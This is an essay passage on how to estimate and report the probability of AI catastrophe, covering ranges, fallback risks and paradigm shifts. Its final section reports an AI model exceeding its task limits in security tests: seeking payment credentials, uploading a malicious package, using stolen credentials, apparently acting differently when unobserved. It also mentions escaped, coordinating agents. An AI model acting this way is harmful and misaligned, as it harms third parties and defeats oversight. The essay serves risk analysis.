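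Kapoor and colleagues now want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, to be central to managing AI risks, with alignment as only one part of the defence. This fits the 2024 argument, since a government can strengthen its hospitals and computer networks without first agreeing on a probability of extinction.

### Starting assumptions that evidence may not correct

A LessWrong post makes a more mathematical case against giving a single number. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure on the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid hitting Earth is canonical, because astronomers agree on how orbits work and new observations bring their estimates closer together. The post argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't canonical, and wouldn't be even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power.

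Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and another puts it at 50%, and both expect any catastrophe to come after AI becomes much more capable. Until then, a year without a catastrophe is equally likely on both views. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely either way doesn't change the odds, so after ten such years their estimates would still be 2% and 50%.

The starting figures differ because people start with different concepts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today will eventually die if nothing changes. Yudkowsky replied with a parable in which the AI is more like an incoming asteroid. A Bayesian normally gives simpler explanations more weight at the start, but an explanation that is simple in one set of concepts can be complicated in another.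 New evidence can even widen the disagreement. If an AI finds thousands of security flaws, one person may see a dangerous ability and the other a way to repair software.

The definition of catastrophe can also cause problems. If it means a permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can confirm it, because people might recover later. Forecasters who choose different cutoffs for "permanent" are estimating different events. A definition such as a tenth of humanity dying within five years avoids this problem.

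One reader objected that inhabitants of a planet that had never been hit by a meteor could still work out what a Moon-sized one would do. The reader argued that people likewise know a lot about algorithms, economics and politics, and could use that knowledge to test the arguments about AI. The post's author answered that everyone agrees on how meteors work, whereas people disagree about what mechanism would make AI dangerous or safe, and more data won't help settle that disagreement if both sides predicted it.

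But the two sides make some different predictions. Someone who expects AI agents to stay within their instructions should have been more surprised by the agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in 2026 than someone who expects AI to seek resources. So far, such evidence hasn't changed people's views very much. The researchers behind the 2023 debates between sceptics and worried experts expected even one of the best tests to narrow the gap only slightly. The post recommends agreeing in advance on warning signs and what each would mean. For example, both sides might agree to raise their estimates if an AI illicitly acquired $100 million worth of computing power.

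The post argues that the evidence and the reasonable starting assumptions leave a range of numbers, not that any number is as good as any other. The range is wider when the assumptions differ more.

### Reporting a range

The economist Charles Manski has developed methods for cases in which data narrow down an answer without fully determining it. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question, and 400 answer yes, 400 answer no and 200 don't reply. Without assumptions about those 200 people, the share who would say yes could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Reporting 50% would assume that the people who didn't reply are like those who did.

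A forecaster can treat a discount in the same way. Suppose their argument gives a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is sound, they think it could reasonably be anywhere from 30% to 90% likely to be sound, and they put the risk if it is unsound at between 1% and 30%. The lowest estimate is

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 1% = 15.7%,

and the highest is

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% = 48%.

A reader learns more from "16% to 48%" than from "about 30%", because the range shows how much depends on judgement.

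Giving a range also distinguishes between two kinds of 50% estimate. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and nobody expects to learn anything before the toss that would change this. A person who knows nothing about a question might also say 50%, but could move to 5% or 95% after an afternoon's reading. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on why two such estimates can call for different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of extinction risk from AI lack a sound basis in evidence and that the range of reasonable opinion is wide.

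A range is sometimes too wide to support a decision. If a safety measure is worth taking whenever the risk is above 5%, a range of 16% to 48% is enough to justify it, but a range of 1% to 48% includes figures on both sides of the threshold. The decision-maker then needs another rule, such as preparing for the worst figure in the range or averaging the figures. Averaging produces a single number again, and often a high one. For example, someone who finds 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% equally plausible has a median of 1% but an average of about 12%.

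A range can also combine separate estimates rather than express one person's uncertainty at a single time. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, puts Scott Alexander's probability of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Alexander gave those two estimates three years apart, and the lower one assumes that AI has already become too powerful to stop.

### When "unknowable" turns into "low"

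The economist Tyler Cowen made another argument from ignorance in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). Nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels when they were first used, and he thinks nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific future is unlikely, including one where AI destroys humanity. He also thinks that people who reason at length about the far future become too gloomy, because it is easier to imagine destruction than how a changed world would work.

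Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that this was a fallacy, the "safe uncertainty fallacy" of going from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Not knowing what it would do wouldn't reassure anyone. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, such as trade, converts or uranium, wouldn't reduce the chance of their killing everyone to 1%, because the items on the list aren't equally likely.

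Base rates don't justify the reassuring conclusion, because they depend on which past cases are counted. One person can say that none of a hundred major inventions has killed humanity. Alexander answers that a more intelligent human species has arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times, and that the earlier species died out each time. LessWrong users call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

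Catastrophe could happen in many ways, so it can be likely even though Cowen is right that each detailed story about the future is unlikely. If there were 1,000 equally likely futures and 300 of them ended in catastrophe, each future would have a probability of 0.1%, but the chance of catastrophe would be 30%.

Alexander is also wrong to write that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it 50%. AI could kill everyone, kill most people but not everyone, or take permanent control without killing most people. At most one of these can happen, so they can't each have a 50% chance. Total ignorance supports neither 50% nor a low estimate, which strengthens the case of those who prefer ranges.

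Cowen's essay is better on what people can choose. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to stay on the ground. AI might also help with other existential risks. That could justify going ahead even at a fairly high probability of catastrophe, but only if the other options are about as dangerous. Cowen ruled out international cooperation, for example, while Alexander in 2026 gave a 40% chance of a well-designed pause between the United States and China.

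Critics accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of a subtler version of the same fallacy. The two want governments to choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader of their essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. The reader added that if forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't confidently say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

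The essay does lean towards low numbers. It explains at length why estimates may be too high. For instance, the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to aim high. The essay mentions possible reasons for underestimation only in a footnote, which dismisses them as less persuasive.

Their best answer, in the same footnote, is that the burden of proof falls on people who cite high estimates to justify restricting what others may do, so those people have to defend their estimates against the charge of exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor would want to examine low estimates just as closely if anyone used them to justify restrictions. This is a reasonable principle for a free society, and it doesn't require them to believe that the risk is low. But companies that build dangerous AI also impose a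 risk on people who never agreed to it. Governments make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Saying that the probability is unknown doesn't settle who should carry the burden of proof for AI, which is a political question.

### What the number changes in practice

Some decisions are the same whether the chance of AI killing everyone is 2%, 20% or 90%. Even at 2%, testing AI systems before release and protecting them from theft are well worth the expense.

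A long pause is different because it costs a lot. Suppose that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction by a quarter, and that the delay to AI-designed medicines would cost 100 million lives. Counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, the pause would do this:

| Risk of extinction without a pause | Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved | Worth 100 million lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
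| 2% | 0.5 points | 41 million | No |
| 20% | 5 points | 410 million | Yes |
| 90% | 22.5 points | 1.8 billion | Yes |

With these invented figures, the pause is worthwhile if the risk is above about 5%. A discount from 6% to 4% would therefore reverse the decision, while a much larger one, from 90% to 66%, would not. Someone who also counts all the people who might live in the future will put the threshold far lower, perhaps so low that no plausible discount would change the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God.

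Whether someone puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% or 90% affects which drastic plans they would support. Suppose a plan to stop AI by force would replace that risk with a 30% chance of an equally bad war. The plan would lower the overall risk for someone who starts at 90% but raise it for someone who starts at 20%. The estimate also affects which research seems worth doing. At 20%, improving the safety methods that companies already use is a sensible career, but somebody at 90% probably expects those methods to fail and would rather work on stopping development.

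In all these cases, the decision depends on how much an action changes the risk as well as on the risk itself. If everyone were sure that astronomers would deflect an incoming asteroid, the chance of extinction would be close to 0%, but cancelling the deflection because the risk was so low would be a terrible mistake. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute without knowing how worried to be. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, that would save over eight million lives on average. The calculation is the same whether the risk starts at 2% or 90%, though someone still has to estimate the size of the reduction. Forecasting what an action would change is hard, and Alexander lists conditional forecasts, which ask how one event would affect the chance of another, among the things AI forecasters have yet to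 master.

Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 80% will want to spend nearly everything on reducing that risk. At Nuño Sempere's 10%, other dangers make up a larger share of the total, including dangers that nobody has listed. Sempere's forecasting group thought an unlisted cause was more likely than AI to kill a million people in a year. Nobody can design a specific defence against an unlisted danger, but bunkers and teams that can respond quickly would help against many different ones, so the case for funding them is stronger at 10% than at 80%.

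These measures protect less well against the kind of AI Yudkowsky worries about. In the ending of *AI 2027* that Pinker quotes, an AI releases biological weapons in major cities and then sends drones to kill the survivors in their bunkers. A bunker would be more useful in a pandemic or a nuclear war, or against an AI that did not try to hunt down the last few people.

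## What to believe if the argument for catastrophe is wrong

Anyone who lowers an estimate of AI catastrophe because the argument for it may be wrong also has to estimate how likely catastrophe would be if the argument is wrong. This fallback probability is r in the formula estimate = w × p + (1 − w) × r, where w is the chance that the argument is sound and p is the risk if it is. People who agree on w and p can still reach very different estimates because they disagree on r. If two forecasters both set w at 50% and p at 90%, but one sets r at zero and the other sets it at 80%, their estimates are 45% and 85%.

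### How doubt raises a tiny risk

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used this formula to criticise safety reports with extremely low risk estimates. Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and even if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The overall risk is then

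0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A more reassuring report would hardly change the answer. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper that makes the same point, mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster. If we use that number instead of one in a billion, the answer is still about one in a million.

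One in a thousand may be too low an estimate for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them checked as carefully as the top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also looked at a safety analysis for an earlier American collider, which used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. The analysis did have a gap, which nobody fixed until the collider had been running for five years.

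They point out that their reasoning also applies to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take such reports at face value, the estimate in the example would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### How far doubt can lower a high estimate

Ord and colleagues note that the formula applies to high estimates as well as low ones, so doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high estimate. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) makes a similar point about predictions such as election forecasts. If a model gives one candidate a nearly 100% chance of winning, someone who relies on it should be less confident than that because the model may be wrong.

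The same amount of doubt changes a high estimate much less, though. If an argument gives a 90% chance of catastrophe, and w and r are the same as in the collider example, the estimate falls only to 89.9%. The tiny risk in that example rose a thousandfold because the chance of error was so much larger than the risk itself. Nothing like that can happen to a 90% estimate, so *Probing the Improbable* doesn't by itself support a large discount. To justify one, a forecaster has to think the argument for AI catastrophe is far less reliable than a physics calculation, which is easy to believe, and then say how much less.

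Since (1 − w) × r can't be negative, the estimate can't fall below w × p, so w can be at most the estimate divided by p. To get from 90% to 20%, a forecaster therefore needs a w of at most 20 ÷ 90, or about 22%. Even that assumes an r of zero, meaning that AI could not cause a catastrophe in any way if this one argument failed. For other values of r, the required w is (estimate − r) ÷ (p − r). The table shows how likely the argument can be to be sound if it gives 90% and the forecaster reports a lower number:

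| Reported estimate | If r is 0 | If r is 1% | If r is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 55% | 50% |
| 20% | 22% | 21% | 13% |
| 5% | 6% | 4% | Impossible |

It can be reasonable to think that the argument is probably unsound, but only for a reason specific to this argument. Any argument may have a flaw that nobody has thought of, including the ones people are right to trust.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can be wrong into errors in its background theory, errors in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and errors in the calculations. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954 American bomb designers understood the theory but left part of the reaction out of their model, so a test they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons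 yielded 15.

For AI, the theory might be that very capable systems seek power, and the model might be that companies will build such systems roughly as they do now. The calculations matter less. If the theory has an 80% chance of being adequate, and the model has an 80% chance of being adequate if the theory is, then w is 64% and the estimate can't go below 58%. To reach 20%, both chances would have to be about 47%. A forecaster who estimates 20% should be able to say which part they doubt that much.

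A second argument can also make a large discount harder to justify. The main safety study for the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments about black holes, so that if one failed, the next still gave some assurance of safety. Suppose there were two independent arguments for AI catastrophe, each with a 70% chance of being sound and each enough, if sound, to make the risk 90%. The chance that at least one is sound would be 91%, so the overall estimate would be at least about 82%. But if both arguments assume that training gives AI systems unintended goals, one mistake could make both unsound, and the second would add little.

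### Fifty per cent, from ignorance

If the argument fails and the forecaster has nothing else to go on, a 50% chance of catastrophe can seem like the honest fallback. Alexander defends this view best in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, using the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" A person who has never heard either word has no more reason to say yes than no, so answering 5% would imply that they knew something about bloxors.

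This applies the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. But the answer depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. If the options are that AI causes a catastrophe or doesn't, each gets a half. If the options are that very powerful AI never arrives, arrives and stays under human control, or arrives and escapes it, catastrophe gets a third. If the forecaster then splits the loss of control into a version where people survive and one where they don't, catastrophe covers two of the four options and is back at a half, even though the forecaster has no new evidence.

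Finer or cleverer divisions don't solve this. *counting arguments in ai safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. If an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a random straight line joins two points on the circle, how likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If someone picks the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the third of the circle between the other two corners.
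- If they pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, the answer is 1/2, because the point has to be in the inner half of the radius.
- If they pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall within a smaller circle with a quarter of the area.

Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely. The words "at random" don't specify which set to use, so we would need to know how the line was actually drawn.

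Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the principle of indifference altogether. They say it works for dice only because people make dice to land on each face equally often. Someone who treated every orientation of a falling die as equally likely would expect it to sometimes land on a corner. They also discuss a narrower version from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply the principle only to the basic factors that explain everything else. That version doesn't justify falling back to 50%, because catastrophe would result from many causes. A forecaster would have to list those causes before applying the principle, and so would no longer be arguing from ignorance.

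A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* objects that people can't avoid having a probability. Suppose someone watching another world is offered a bet that pays a billion dollars if everyone there survives superintelligence and loses one cent if they don't. Anyone who takes the bet seems to have a probability in mind. That is true, but taking it hardly narrows the probability down, since the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of survival is more than one in 100 billion.

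Alexander doesn't assign 50% to every uncertain claim. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he suspects it doesn't, because most things don't cure cancer. So even the best defence of 50% supports using it only as a last resort, when no base rate is available.

### The record of past disasters

The case for using past disasters as a fallback is better than it first looks. The fallback is the risk that remains when an argument for catastrophe turns out to be unsound, and people have made many unsound ones. Usually, no other catastrophe followed. For example, the famines that Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s never came on the scale he expected, and no unrelated disaster took their place.

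A record with no disasters still doesn't make r zero. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a disaster in the next case by adding one to the number of past disasters, then dividing by the number of past cases plus two. If none of a hundred major inventions has killed humanity, the rule gives 1 ÷ 102, or about 1%, for the next one.

The larger difficulty is choosing the reference class, the set of past cases to count. Alexander gave as a rival example the roughly dozen times that a more intelligent human species arose from an earlier one and, by his account, wiped it out. Laplace's rule then gives 13 ÷ 14, or about 93%. A forecaster who just looks for "the base rate" can therefore get almost any value of r.

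One way to choose is to ask why the argument failed. If it failed because AI systems never come to have goals of their own, AI is a tool and other inventions are a fair comparison. If it got some details wrong but AI still ends up far more capable than people and acts on its own, the earlier human species are a closer match, although none of them designed its successor. A forecaster might think that an unsound argument would mean an 80% chance of the tool case, with a risk of 1%, and a 20% chance of the other case, with a risk of 40%. Then

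r = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8%.

The numbers are invented, but the method lets people argue about each one. It also shows that most of the fallback risk can come from a minority of the ways the argument might fail.

### Only survivors can look back

Another possible problem with the record is that any observer will find that their own species has survived so far, however dangerous the universe is. Life's survival for nearly four billion years is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against frequent disasters that could destroy the Earth or more. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised this problem, which the American collider's safety analysis had overlooked, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). They corrected for it and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

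*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that past frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had set out a simple model of the effect. Suppose a disaster had a 50% chance of happening in some past period, and people had a 10% chance of surviving it. In 50% of possible histories there was no disaster, and in another 5% people survived one. Only about 9% of surviving populations (5 in 55) would therefore find the disaster in their past, even though its probability was 50%.

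Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this doesn't bias estimates from the historical record, because survival is itself evidence. In the world just described, the disaster had a 50% chance; in a safer world, it might have a 5% chance. Among survivors, 91% in the dangerous world and 99.5% in the safer one would see a clean record, so the record alone favors the safer world by a factor of only 1.09. But people survive in 55% of histories in the dangerous world and 95.5% in the safer one, which favors the safer world by a further factor of 1.74, or 1.9 in total. Someone watching safely from another planet would get the same result, because they would see a clean record in 95% of the safer world's histories and 50% of the dangerous world's.

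Rose (2024) posted the paper for discussion under the same title, and a commenter called Trammell worked through a similar case. A planet's annual extinction risk is either one half or one tenth, with equal initial probability. After one safe year, the chance that the risk is one half falls from 50% to about 36%. The chance would fall by the same amount after a dry year if the risk were of rain instead of extinction. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that with two planets, one theory of how to reason about one's own existence gives 38.5% instead. Trammell traced the difference to a separate puzzle, and Finnveden found this convincing. Alexander thought the shadow might still exist if there are many planets and one accepts strange assumptions about which observers to count.

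Trammell's explanation seems right to me for ordinary cases, and it also saves what was correct in the older argument.

If something has never happened, its past frequency of zero is too low an estimate of its probability. But this is true of any such event, whether rain or extinction, and Laplace's rule already allows for it by giving these events a probability above zero.

The dispute matters less for AI than for asteroids or volcanoes. Even if people can read the record without bias, no superintelligence existed during those four billion years. Long survival is good evidence that natural disasters are rare, but it gives a forecaster almost no information about r unless AI resembles the dangers that people have already survived.

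### A high fallback, if most outcomes exclude people

Those most concerned about AI think that very few of the goals an AI could have would leave room for people, so they expect catastrophe even if their account of how it happens is wrong. This argument also relies on counting possibilities, so Bertrand's paradox seems to undermine it. The best defence comes from the commenter who proposed the billion-dollar bet. There may be no single correct way to divide up the possible goals, but almost every way gives friendly ones a tiny share unless someone deliberately builds friendliness into the division. Bertrand's answers ranged from a quarter to a half, but if every reasonable method gave an answer below one in a million, it wouldn't matter much which one was right.

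*Counting arguments in AI safety* responds with an example from biology. Of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Yet legs are common among such animals, because evolution favors them. Nobody knows yet how hard it is to set up a training process that favors sparing people the way evolution favors legs.

Belrose and Pope describe an experiment that shows how strongly training can favor rare outcomes. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced neural networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Many of these bad networks had settings close to those of good networks, yet ordinary training still produced a network that was right 98.5% of the time on new examples. The experiment shows that bad possibilities can be numerous and close to good ones without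 being likely, though it doesn't show that training will produce friendly goals.

The commenter defended counting arguments but largely accepted that whether a network is friendly depends mostly on the details of its training. Using numbers made up for illustration, the commenter put the chance of friendliness at practically zero for a random superintelligent network, about 20% for one that starts by learning from human text, and perhaps 50% after further training, so even on this view disaster is not nearly certain.

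A forecaster who sets r high may also be using the same argument twice, since r applies only if the argument for catastrophe is unsound. If the forecaster got 90% from the claim that friendly goals are rare, that claim may be the part that is wrong, so it can't also justify a high r. Justifying a high r requires routes to disaster that don't depend on that claim.

Harms lists several dangers that could remain even if the argument for catastrophe is wrong. An AI could do exactly what an evil user wants. One rogue system among many obedient ones could threaten humanity with a weapon that the others can't stop. People could also hand over control little by little to keep up with their competitors. Even the blogger whom Harms criticises for optimism puts the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in ways other than misalignment at about 8%. These dangers are a good reason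 to keep r well above zero, but they don't justify setting it anywhere near 90%.

### What other people think

Other people's estimates are an appealing fallback because someone else may have noticed what the forecaster missed. *Epistemic modesty* (2017) describes two people who are equally intelligent and well informed and share the same starting assumptions. One gives a claim a 20% probability and the other gives it 80%. At least one of them is missing something, and each is equally likely to be, so both should move to 50%. This number depends on what the two people believe, unlike a 50% chosen out of ignorance. If they had started at 20% and 40%, they would have moved to 30%.

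Other people's overall estimate is usually too high to use for r, the risk if the argument for catastrophe is unsound, because it includes some chance that the argument is sound. Suppose a forecaster's peers put the risk at 10% on average. They think the argument has a 10% chance of being sound, and that the risk would be 90% if it were. That accounts for 9 of their 10 percentage points. The remaining point comes from the 90% of cases in which the argument is unsound, so their r is 1 ÷ 90, or about 1.1%. A forecaster who used 10% for r would set it nine times too high.

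It makes more sense to work out an estimate first and then move the whole of it towards other people's. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends keeping the original estimate separate from the adjusted one. The original, or inside view, is usually more useful to publish, because a reader who averages estimates that already include other people's views will count some of those views more than once. Forecasters still have to decide whose views to include.

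### Applying the same doubt to low estimates

The rule that doubt should raise low estimates as well as lower high ones has its largest effect on estimates that start close to zero. Suppose a worried person's argument gives 90% and a sceptic's gives 0.1%, and each argument has a 70% chance of being sound. Their estimates then depend on r as follows:

| Fallback, r | Worried person, starting at 90% | Sceptic, starting at 0.1% |
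|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.3% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 66% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 78% | 15.1% |

With a fallback of 10%, the worried person's estimate falls by about a quarter, while the sceptic's becomes 31 times as high. The two still disagree widely, but the sceptic's original number contributes only 0.07 of the 3.1 percentage points in the sceptic's new estimate.

Toby Ord and his two colleagues explicitly accept this symmetry in *Probing the Improbable*. Harms does too, saying that the story in which humans stay in power could also fail in ways nobody has listed. The blogger agrees that the difficulty of predicting the future counts against extreme confidence "in either direction" but still puts the risk from misalignment at 2.6%. Harms thinks that by the blogger's own standards the number should be closer to Ord's estimate of about 10%.

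Others apply the doubt in only one direction. Tyler Cowen treats every particular future as a "distant possibility", so his agnosticism can lower an estimate of catastrophe but never raise one. Yudkowsky mostly applies his doubts to plans for survival, which has the opposite effect. Sempere says that doubt should move an estimate towards 50%, but he says this only about high probabilities.

Sceptics who get their estimate from a base rate can fairly object to raising it for unknown unknowns. Someone who says 1% because of Laplace's rule has already allowed for surprises, and raising the number again would count them twice. Someone who takes their number straight from a detailed argument that AI can't take over can't make this objection, because they haven't allowed for the argument being wrong.

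A sceptic might also object that this reasoning makes everything look dangerous, because nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out. AI is different because people have described ways it could cause a catastrophe. A sceptic who thinks those accounts are wrong still has to allow some chance that they are right.

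The table is probably biased towards the sceptic, because it uses the same fallback, r, for both people. The worried person's r is the risk if the case for catastrophe fails, while the sceptic's is the risk if the case for safety fails. In that second situation the worried person may well have been right, so the sceptic's fallback should usually be higher. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% and has a 10% fallback has to be about 96% sure that the case for safety is sound to keep their estimate from rising above 0.5%. With a 50% fallback, they have to be more than 99% sure.

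## Whether a paradigm shift would lower the risk

A forecaster can think the argument for catastrophe is right about one kind of AI and still lower the estimate because developers may build another kind. Many of the arguments date from a time when researchers pictured AI as an ideal agent or a program that rewrites itself, but developers built language models instead. The design could change again. Someone may also find a reliable way to align AI of any design. People call both kinds of change paradigm shifts, but they affect an estimate in different ways.

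### From ideal agents to language models

Sempere traces many of the arguments to two early pictures of AI. One is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that considers every computable theory of its surroundings, gives simpler theories more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it because it would need unlimited computing power. The other is a much stronger version of Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that discovered rules of thumb and could modify its own rules.

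Sempere thinks pictures of AI like AIXI are good for coming up with things that could go wrong but don't show that they will. AIXI pursues one fixed goal without limit, so it is easy to imagine such an agent taking over the world, but it is less clear that a language model would. Sempere lists other worries that may not apply by default to AI in the near term, including alien values, self-improvement, and an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people. Sempere doesn't know which of these worries carry over, and so lowers the probability of catastrophe somewhat.

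Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also questioned Sempere's selection argument, replied that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, makes catastrophe more likely on balance. He thinks training large neural networks on examples is a surprisingly opaque way to build an intelligent system and gives developers few ways to control what goes on inside. Cotra similarly argues in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* that developers search for a program that does a task well, but usually know little about how it works. Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) adds that developers can't use real examples of an AI killing people to train it not to, so they have to use imperfect substitutes.

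Opacity makes an AI's goals harder to check without making them bad. Quintin Pope thinks human values form in a fairly simple way, on principles not very different from those of deep learning. If he is right, the move from AIXI to neural networks made AI more like people, even though it also made AI harder to interpret. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope put the chance of doom at around 5%.

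Bensinger also doubted that milder early systems should reassure anyone, because they would help only if people used them, or the extra time, to prevent more dangerous systems later. He asked Sempere what AI could do to save the world five or more years before it could end it.

### The same conclusion from a different design

If people expected catastrophe from the old AI designs and still expect it from the new one, their argument may never have depended much on the design. Clara Collier raises this problem in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Asterisk*. She writes that the core of the book's story dates from 2005 to 2008, when Yudkowsky assumed that people would write AI by hand. The book reaches the same conclusion even though the design and training methods have changed completely since then.

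The book argues that we should expect AI to have strange values partly because developers grow it rather than craft it. But in 2006 Yudkowsky already expected strange values from crafted AI, because he thought an AI's values would change abruptly as it improved itself. Collier argues that if that is right, it hardly matters how people built the earlier, weaker systems.

Growing AI might even help, because the most capable systems learn from human writing. Collier points out that the motives behind their bad behaviour have so far been familiar. Chatbots flatter users because flattery keeps people engaged, and an early Microsoft chatbot acted like a jealous girlfriend. Companies have since made open hostility very rare. Collier agrees that these fixes may not work on far more capable AI, but objects that the book describes the problem without mentioning them.

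A commenter on *chapter 17 surprised me for how well it anticipated modern AI doomerism* argues that if writers foresaw the danger in the 19th century, the case for it can't depend much on the details of deep learning. Someone replied that the case was never meant to depend on them, because it rests on general ideas about how agents pursue goals.

The reply is reasonable. If the argument applies to any sufficiently capable agent, a new design is no reason to lower the estimate. But the argument then can't rely on the details of today's design. Someone who raised their estimate because neural networks are opaque should be willing to lower it if developers switch to systems whose workings they can read.

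### Which old worries have appeared

Real models now provide some evidence about which old worries carried over. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model was told to find a secret piece of information on a target machine and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

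The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

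Mythos 5 looked for money and access when its only goal was to finish an exercise, as the argument for catastrophe predicts. Nobody had designed it as an ideal agent, so this worry, at least, doesn't depend on AIXI.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) largely accepted this as the explanation for its behaviour. Anthropic's researchers then reran the model from different points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real didn't change its behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and was interpreting the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

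Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight, all of which people had long worried about. But the OpenAI agents that escaped in 2026 did work together, so Anthropic's four cases don't rule out coordination in general. A different Claude model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, though it usually continued when researchers reran the test. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which hints that it behaved differently when watched.

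Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was, and the company couldn't find a single cause. It was also assessing its own products, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

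A forecaster who discounted the old arguments because they were about hypothetical agents should now discount them somewhat less, since real models do gather resources and ignore limits to finish a task. These incidents are much weaker evidence that models have alien values or want to rule the world, so the forecaster can keep more of the original discount for arguments that depend on either.

### A safer design or a more dangerous one

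Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects the next AI design to be safer. Brown University (2026) reports that he sees large language models as essentially a dead end and that his new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion. He wants AI to learn a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of its actions. A system could then use these predictions to choose the actions that best meet its objective.

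In slides from a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's behaviour with further training, can cover only a small fraction of the prompts users could type. LeCun's systems would instead apply guardrails, or limits on acceptable plans, each time they choose what to do. In principle, the guardrails would still apply in situations the systems had not encountered.

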